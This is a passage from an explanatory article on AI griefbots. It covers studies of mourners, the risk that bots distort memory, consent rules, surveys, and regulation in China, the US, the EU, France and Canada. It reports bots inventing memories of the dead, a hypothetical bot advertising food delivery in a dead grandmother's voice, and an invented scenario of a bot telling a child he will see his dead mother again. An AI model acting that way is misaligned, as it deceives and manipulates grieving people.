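News reports made the study sound more conclusive than it was. *Study finds humans will talk to AI ghosts of the dead* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported a unanimous preference for the first-person bots, but one participant preferred the third-person version because it "felt less like impersonating". *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026), published by Science News in July, appears to cover the same study, since its summary gives the same main result. Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) is an interview with Manning about the study. These reports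 shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### Twenty-six people in China

Li and Lan, at Fudan University in Shanghai, studied people who had chosen to use griefbots in their own lives. They interviewed 26 people, 20 of them women, for 40 minutes to an hour each. The participants had used their bots for between one month and two years, and half had recreated a grandparent.

Some users corrected their bots' mistakes or explained them away. One woman told her father's bot that he had never talked to her that way. A man whose uncle's bot kept forgetting things decided that this was normal at his uncle's age. Most users said that the conversations brought them relief. One participant had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the bot about it, she felt forgiven, though she knew that it wasn't real. Another had confided in a friend and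 been told to move forward, whereas the chatbot was available at any hour and would discuss the subject as often as the participant wanted.

Some users were wary. A man who had recreated a friend was afraid of getting attached and then being hurt again when he remembered that it was only AI. The bot's mistakes could help, because an answer that contradicted a real memory reminded people that they were talking to AI. Better models might make fewer of these mistakes and so remove some of the reminders.

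Participants in the Colorado study had similar worries, mostly about other people. One found her own conversation meaningful but thought her brother could become addicted, because he was still asking how the dead woman could have done this to him. She feared he would keep asking the bot that question and never be satisfied with the answer.

### How much the comfort proves

These studies show that some mourners find griefbots comforting, but they can't show how many do or whether the comfort lasts. Neither measured grief before and after people used a griefbot, or compared users with similar mourners who had no bot.

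Both studies also selected people who were likely to be positive about griefbots. Manning and colleagues accepted only volunteers who were willing to talk to an AI version of someone they had lost, and 12 of the 16 had lost that person at least three years earlier. Only two had been bereaved within the past year, when a griefbot might affect people most. Li and Lan recruited from online communities interested in digital mourning and required at least a month's use, which excluded anyone who tried a griefbot once and found it horrible.

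Even perfectly random samples of this size would miss a lot of harm. Suppose griefbots seriously harmed one mourner in six. The chance that a random group of 16 would contain none of them is:

(5/6)^16 ≈ 5%

If the true rate of harm were one in ten, there would be about a 6% chance that nobody in a group of 26 was harmed. So even if every participant felt fine, a study that size could not rule out a rate of harm that would be unacceptable in a medicine.

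The Colorado study has its own weaknesses. A researcher screened every answer, so the study doesn't show what an unsupervised bot might have produced, and each person tried the bot in only one session. The paper is also inconsistent about whom two participants had lost, which is a small error but an awkward one, because the study concludes that the relationship matters more than the technology.

Li and Lan's study covers longer use, but they interviewed people only once. Their account of how memories changed over the months therefore depends on participants' recollections, which the bots may have altered.

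### The scarf

One of the Fudan participants showed an old photograph to the bot of her grandmother. It replied that the day had been very windy, and that she had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it, or "did the agent invent it?" She couldn't find out from the conversation, and her grandmother was no longer alive to ask.

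In a November 2026 paper, the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward defines mnemonic distortion as a harm in which a bot's false portrayals become part of a survivor's memory of the dead person. In the worst case, the inventions replace real memories. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) explains the paper at length.

A griefbot gives accurate and invented answers in the same voice, with the same pet names, and doesn't mark which are invented. Ward accepts that human memory is also unreliable. People reconstruct the past each time they recall it, and a brother's version of a childhood holiday can change his sister's. But the brother was there, and she can ask him how he knows. Ward compares a griefbot to a biography of an author you already know well. You recognise much of it as true, so you believe the rest, including passages the biographer made up.

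Unlike a photograph, a griefbot generates new claims about the dead person. Mourners can absorb these claims even if they want only closeness. Someone who asks a simulated father about today's news, for example, still comes away with an idea of what he would have thought. Grief may also make people less able to check what they are told.

Some experimental evidence supports the general mechanism. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American study in which a chatbot slipped small errors into conversations. Participants formed more false memories and remembered less of the correct information. The study wasn't about dead relatives, and its chatbot introduced the errors on purpose. Nobody has tested whether mourners would guard their memories of a mother more carefully than the details of an experiment, or be more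 willing to accept a lovely story about her.

The Colorado results make the worry more serious because participants judged the bots by tone and vocabulary, which can be right when the facts are wrong, and often asked about things they themselves had never known. One suggested topic was a grandparent's time at college. The bots had only a short description to work from, so they must have invented most of any answer about it.

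A griefbot built from a short description therefore protects privacy better but invents more. Uploading Anna's whole thread would give the model more facts but would also expose the cousin and the friend. Leaving out painful material also has a drawback. A woman in the Fudan study said she would gradually forget her father's sternness because she didn't want him to be like that. If Anna's sister uploaded only the happy years, the bot would have no record of their quarrels and might deny that they happened.

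Ward thinks the risk depends on design. Fredbot avoids invented quotations, as do HereAfter and StoryFile, which play recordings. But a real quotation from Fred can still mislead when it answers a question he was never asked. A bot that generates new text could show which messages each answer draws on, since a retrieval system already selects them, and indicate when there were none. This might spoil the illusion for some people, and others might ignore the labels as they ignored the third person. But when the bot described a windy day, Anna's sister could look up the date in the thread and read what Anna had written, if she had kept her own copy.

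## Whose consent should a griefbot need, and what do the rules require?

Anna's sister can upload the message thread without asking anyone. Anna left no instructions, and their mother, who finds the idea grotesque, has no say. A law could require consent from the dead person, the heirs, the person who uses the bot, or some combination of them. That choice would determine whether a griefbot of Anna could be made, and it would have changed the outcome for two people whose imitations made the news.

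### A stranger's chatbot and a family's video

Jennifer Crecente was 18 when a former boyfriend murdered her in 2006. In October 2024, a search alert led her father to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated her. A user had made it without asking the family. Its profile wrongly described her as a video game journalist, which had been her uncle's job.

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage incident in Arizona in 2021. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI version of him forgave Horcasitas in words written by Pelkey's sister. According to CNIL, she was convinced that her brother would have forgiven his killer, but couldn't say so herself. The judge praised the video and said he had heard the forgiveness. *The right to stay dead*, a 2026 opinion piece by a Canadian lawyer in National Magazine, reports that the judge still imposed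 a sentence a year longer than prosecutors had asked for, and that Horcasitas has appealed.

| Whose consent the law requires | Crecente's chatbot | Pelkey's video | Anna's griefbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dead person's, given in life | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The heirs' | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on who the heirs are and whether one can veto |
| The user's | Allowed | Unclear, because the audience was a court | Allowed |
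| The dead person's and the user's | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The heirs', unless the dead person refused | Forbidden | Allowed | The same dispute between heirs |

### What each rule gets wrong

Requiring the dead person's consent protects Jennifer, but it would also rule out griefbots of almost everyone who died before about 2020, since hardly any of them could have imagined being asked. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From mourning to machine* defends giving people this choice on grounds of dignity, and notes that the law already honours wills and do-not-resuscitate orders. Both comparisons are imperfect, because somebody has to inherit a house whether or not its owner wrote a will, and a do-not-resuscitate order protects a patient who is still alive. Nobody has to make a griefbot, which is a reason to treat silence as refusal. But a rule that did so would forbid a widow from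 typing her husband's favourite jokes into a chatbot at home if he had never given consent, and the state could enforce it only by watching what she typed.

Heirs can at least be asked for consent. Jennifer's father would have refused, and Pelkey's family clearly agreed. For Anna, the answer would depend on inheritance law. If she had no spouse or children and her father was dead, her mother and sister would inherit together in Germany, while in most American states her mother would inherit alone. Where both inherit, requiring every heir's consent would let the mother stop the griefbot, and requiring only one heir's consent would let the sister make it, whatever Anna herself had wanted.

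An article in National Magazine argues that the next of kin should have to follow what the dead person would have wanted, "not what survivors ache to hear". Pelkey's sister could have met that standard by describing her brother's character. Anna's mother and sister would each claim to know what she would have wanted, and the best evidence would be the private messages. A court might therefore have to read those messages to decide whether a company may have them.

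Consent from the heirs also doesn't settle what the imitation may be used for. The National Magazine article argues for banning any attribution of invented opinions to a dead person. That would presumably have kept Pelkey's forgiveness out of court, however sure his sister was that he would have offered it. The ban seems right for a sentencing hearing, where a judge may give the words some weight and the defence can't question the person who supposedly spoke them. Pelkey's sister could have told the court herself what she thought he would say. The ban is harder to justify for a private griefbot, because few people would want to talk to one that had no opinions.

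Requiring the user's consent protects people from unwanted contact. It would stop a griefbot service from sending Anna's mother birthday greetings in Anna's voice. It would not have protected Jennifer, because everyone who talked to the chatbot imitating her had chosen to.

Users also cannot always tell what they are agreeing to. Rebecca Nolan lost her father at 14 and, 15 years later, trained a bot to speak in his voice for a radio documentary. She knew it wasn't him. After about three months, she had a two-hour conversation with it, decided it was hurting her more than helping, and never used it again. Before she made the bot, she had often imagined telling her father her news and hearing his replies. She told CTV News' *AI ghosts are a tool of our age* that he now seemed to live inside a computer instead, and that she felt the loss of that relationship. She also said that the voice-cloning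 company presumably now owned part of his voice, a problem her own consent could not fix for him.

### What people say they would allow

In a November 2024 survey for CNIL, only 8% of 2,112 adults in France said they would certainly let relatives use their data to train an AI system after their death, and another 20% said they probably would. Answers were much the same about supplying the data themselves while alive. CNIL concludes that people object to the practice itself rather than to losing control of their data.

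Respondents were even less keen to talk to an AI version of somebody they had lost than to permit a griefbot of themselves. The two favourable answers were one and four points lower, for a combined total of about 23%.

These figures give a rough idea of how rarely a rule requiring both people's consent would allow a griefbot. If the dead person's attitude and the survivor's were unrelated, both would agree in about 6% of cases:

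0.28 × 0.23 ≈ 0.06

Relatives probably resemble each other, so the true share would be higher, but it couldn't exceed 23%.

Newer surveys had similar results. Willful, a Canadian company that sells online estate planning, found that 75% of Canadians don't want their partner's memories and personality turned into a chatbot, CTV News reported in July 2026. In Ontario, 76% opposed this and 6% said they would want to keep chatting with a digital version of their partner, according to Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one*. In a survey release reposted by the radio station KBEW 98 Country, most respondents rejected AI recreations of the dead or felt uncomfortable with them, though many accepted AI help with paperwork or writing a memorial. In the same survey, 86% thought it essential that AI tools make clear what is real and what is generated.

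What people say in surveys may not predict what they do after a death. Empathy, an AI company, surveyed more than 6,000 people in Canada, the United States and Britain and found that grieving people were more likely than others to consider using AI tools. Those tools might only help with forms, so the finding isn't good evidence of demand for griefbots. Experts told CTV News that they suspect many people who make griefbots don't admit it publicly. The Canadian question was about a partner, whereas many of Li and Lan's users had recreated a grandparent. None of these surveys counted users, so nobody can say how large the gap is between what people say and what they do.

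CNIL found that people who had already interacted with a dead person's account were 20% to 27% more likely than the whole sample to accept these uses. It suggests that familiarity could make griefbots more acceptable over time. But people who are already comfortable with such things may also be more likely to visit a dead friend's page, which could explain the difference.

The surveys are better evidence about what the default should be than about whether to ban griefbots. If most people would refuse, a law that treats silence as permission will often go against their wishes. But people can find something distasteful without wanting to forbid it, and none of the survey questions were about a ban.

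### Consent on both sides, and a way out

Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of Cambridge made the best-known proposal for combined consent in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024). They distinguish three roles: the "data donor", whose data the bot is built on; the "data recipient", who holds that data after the death; and the "service interactant", who talks to the bot. Anna would be the donor. Her sister would be both recipient and interactant, and her mother would become an interactant only if the bot contacted her. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want consent from both donors and interactants, and would limit these services to adults.

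They argue from invented scenarios. In one, a woman makes a bot of her grandmother, who never agreed to it, and after a free trial it starts recommending a food delivery service in the grandmother's voice. In another, an elderly man secretly pays for a 20-year subscription so that his two adult children can talk to a bot of him after his death. One doesn't want to use it and gets a stream of emails in the father's voice. The other uses it, finds it exhausting, and feels guilty about stopping. Neither can cancel because the contract was between their father and the company.

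The father consented to everything, so this scenario makes a strong case against relying on the donor's consent alone. It also explains why the researchers want procedures for retiring a griefbot, possibly including a digital funeral. Turning off a bot is technically easy, but a user may experience it as abandoning a parent. Nolan stopped without any ceremony, but someone who talks to a bot every night might find it harder.

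Relatives may disagree again over whether to retire a bot. If Anna's sister and a cousin both use the bot and only the cousin wants it gone, the service can end the cousin's access and keep the sister's. That works if the cousin only wants the messages to stop, but not if the cousin thinks the bot demeans Anna. A retirement procedure should also cover the stored data the bot uses.

For people who died without giving consent, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska suggest that a service ask the user making the bot whether they ever talked with the dead person about how that person wanted to be remembered. The question might make Anna's sister pause, but it wouldn't have stopped the user who made Jennifer's chatbot, who could have typed any answer.

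The adults-only limit is based on a third scenario, which National Magazine retells. A dying mother commissions a bot to help her eight-year-old son. The bot comforts him, but when he speaks of her in the past tense, it corrects him and says they will see each other again. The story is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often this would happen. According to National Magazine, children usually grasp that death is permanent between the ages of five and seven. If so, children younger than the boy would be at the greatest risk of confusion, and a limit of 18 is cautious for a 16-year-old who wants to hear a parent's recorded stories.

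### "Do not bot me"

A law could let people refuse to be turned into a bot, instead of requiring their consent. Lilian Edwards, Edina Harbinja and Marisa McVey proposed in *Governing Ghostbots* (2023) that people could do this in their will, with an instruction nicknamed "do not bot me". CNIL describes a related idea, in which heirs would have the exclusive right to make or authorise a bot, so that a dead singer's fans could not release competing versions.

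A clause in a will reaches the executor but not the company building the bot, so the instruction needs to be in a register that companies can search. Matching people to entries would be easier than in a web crawl, because a griefbot service can ask the user for the dead person's full name, date of birth and home town. A dishonest user could still change a letter of the name to avoid a match. The register would also have to be international, since Anna's sister could use a service in any country. CNIL notes that no transnational system lets one jurisdiction automatically recognise another's death certificates. A plain refusal could avoid this problem, because a company could honour it whether or not the person had died, but heirs claiming an exclusive right would still need to prove the death.

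Low take-up would be a bigger weakness. The French survey implies that roughly 72 people in 100 would not want to become a griefbot. If only five of them registered, the other 67 would have no protection. Hardly anyone leaves instructions about their email, and refusing to become a chatbot seems even easier to put off. The register also couldn't stop someone from describing Anna to a general chatbot, because the chatbot may never learn her surname.

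One could object that a refusal gives the dead too much power over the living. If Anna had registered a refusal at 25 and forgotten about it, it would deny her sister a private comfort that affects nobody else. Anyone who agrees with Epicurus that the dead cannot be harmed will find that cruel. On Harbinja's autonomy-based view, Anna's sister has no more right to override the refusal than to ignore Anna's will. A compromise would make a refusal binding on companies and on anything published, but not on what relatives do at home with their own copies.

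### What French public bodies recommend

France's digital ethics committee dealt with griefbots in a 2021 opinion on chatbots. It called for a debate across society, followed by specific regulation and technical limits. It said the rules should cover the dead person's consent, the collection and reuse of their data, how long the bot may operate, and its name. A time limit is an unusual idea, and it would avoid leaving a grieving relative to decide when to shut the bot down. But the committee didn't say how long the limit should be, and a fixed end date could force the "second death" that Morris and Brubaker worry about.

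CNIL's own recommendations of October 2025 are more modest. It wants companies to tell everyone who makes a griefbot, whether of themselves or of somebody else, about the specific risks. It also suggests that platforms holding large numbers of personal conversations let their users object to this use, building on the instructions that French law already lets people leave. Anna could then have set her messaging app to refuse. The setting would bind the app's owner, but her sister has her own copy of the thread and could export it. An ordinary text file would not show a griefbot service that Anna had objected.

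CNIL also suggests testing griefbots for harm to users' mental health, an idea it takes from draft Council of Europe guidelines on neuroscience. It reports a proposal by Nowaczyk-Basińska for trained advisers who would mediate between relatives who disagree, while representing the dead person. An adviser might get Anna's mother and sister to agree on a bot that is built without the messages about the mother and that only the sister can use. CNIL notes that nobody has worked out who would pay for the advisers.

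### China's rules on human-like AI

The binding rules mostly protect people who talk to chatbots, and China's go furthest. The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued interim measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The measures cover services for the Chinese public that imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication in continuing emotional interaction, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A commercial griefbot fits that description closely. It is less certain that the measures cover a general chatbot playing somebody's grandmother, because they exempt question-answering and work assistants that don't involve such interaction.

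Article 14 forbids companies to offer "virtual relatives" or virtual partners to minors, meaning anyone under 18 according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). A 15-year-old in Shanghai therefore can't lawfully get a griefbot of her father from such a service, even if he recorded the material for her and her mother approves. For adults, companies must make clear that the user is dealing with AI, add a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and let the user leave without trying to prolong the conversation. They must not set out to replace human contact or create dependence. They must also announce a closure in advance where possible, so that users have some warning before they lose the griefbot.

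The measures don't mention the dead. Their data rules protect Anna's messages mainly because her sister supplied them. Users can copy or delete their chat records, and a company can't pass interaction data to others without the rights holder's clear consent or a legal basis. A company also needs users' separate consent to train on their sensitive personal information. On a literal reading, this rule would cover what the sister typed about her own drinking but not what she typed about Anna's diagnosis. The Civil Code would help Anna's mother more, because it lets parents sue over harm to a dead child's privacy or reputation.

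Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious breaches or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan if the breach harms someone's life or health. These fines are trivial for a large company, but the authorities can also order it to stop the service.

A second set of Chinese rules would come closer to requiring consent for the imitation itself. In April 2026, the regulator published draft measures on "digital humans" that would ban creating one from other people's personal information without consent, according to GDN Online. The measures define a digital human as a virtual figure that simulates human appearance (Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*), so they would apply to a talking avatar of Anna but probably not to a text-only bot. The consultation closed on 6 May, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative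 Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* still listed the measures as a draft in July. Their effect on griefbots would depend on who may consent for someone who has died.

### American states, the EU and Canada

Some American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friendship or romance. The law firm Orrick summarised them in April in *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). New York's law has applied since November 2025 and California's since January 2026. Both require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that the chatbot isn't human. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Oregon's will let people sue for $1,000 per violation. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes the state laws as fragmented and focused on protecting children and preventing suicide.

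These laws would matter a great deal to a mourner in crisis. But none of the duties Orrick lists concerns the person a chatbot imitates, so Jennifer's father could not have used them. The right of publicity and the proposed NO FAKES Act do concern that person, but they mainly cover commercial use, voices and faces.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. California's general disclosure duty similarly applies only when the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person. A griefbot company could argue that both exceptions apply to a user like Anna's sister, who went to the funeral and knows the bot isn't the dead person. The argument is weak for a user who half believes the bot is that person after months of conversation. New York's law avoids the argument by requiring regular reminders that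 the user is talking to AI.

The AI Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban does not mention grief. Even if a court read "social situation" broadly enough to include it, a takeaway advertisement in a dead grandmother's voice would probably not cause enough harm to be banned. The Act does not require the grandmother's consent.

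| Rule | Status in December 2026 | For the user | For the dead person |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures on human-like AI | In force | AI notices, limits on dependence, deletion of chats, no virtual relatives for minors | Nothing specific |
| China's draft on digital humans | Still a draft in July | Labels, and protection for minors | Possibly consent to use personal information |
| New York and California | In force | AI notices and suicide safeguards | Nothing specific |
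| Oregon and Washington | Apply from January 2027 | Similar duties | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act | In force in stages | AI notice unless obvious | A label on deepfakes, but no consent |
| French Data Protection Act, Article 85 | In force | Nothing specific | Instructions left in life, or objection by heirs |

In Canada, most provinces have no law that plainly stops a relative from making a griefbot at home, according to an article in National Magazine. The federal privacy statute exempts personal and domestic use, and a bill introduced in June 2026 would keep that exemption. The current statute does restrict companies from disclosing a person's information for 20 years after death, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. A messaging company therefore could not simply hand Anna's messages to a griefbot service, but the statute doesn't stop her sister from doing so. The new bill's effect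 on the dead is unclear, according to Now Toronto.

Anna's mother would have a better chance in France. As an heir, she could object under Article 85, and if her other daughter disagreed, they could take the dispute to court. But the article doesn't specify whether the judge should favor the heir who wants the griefbot or the one who objects to it.
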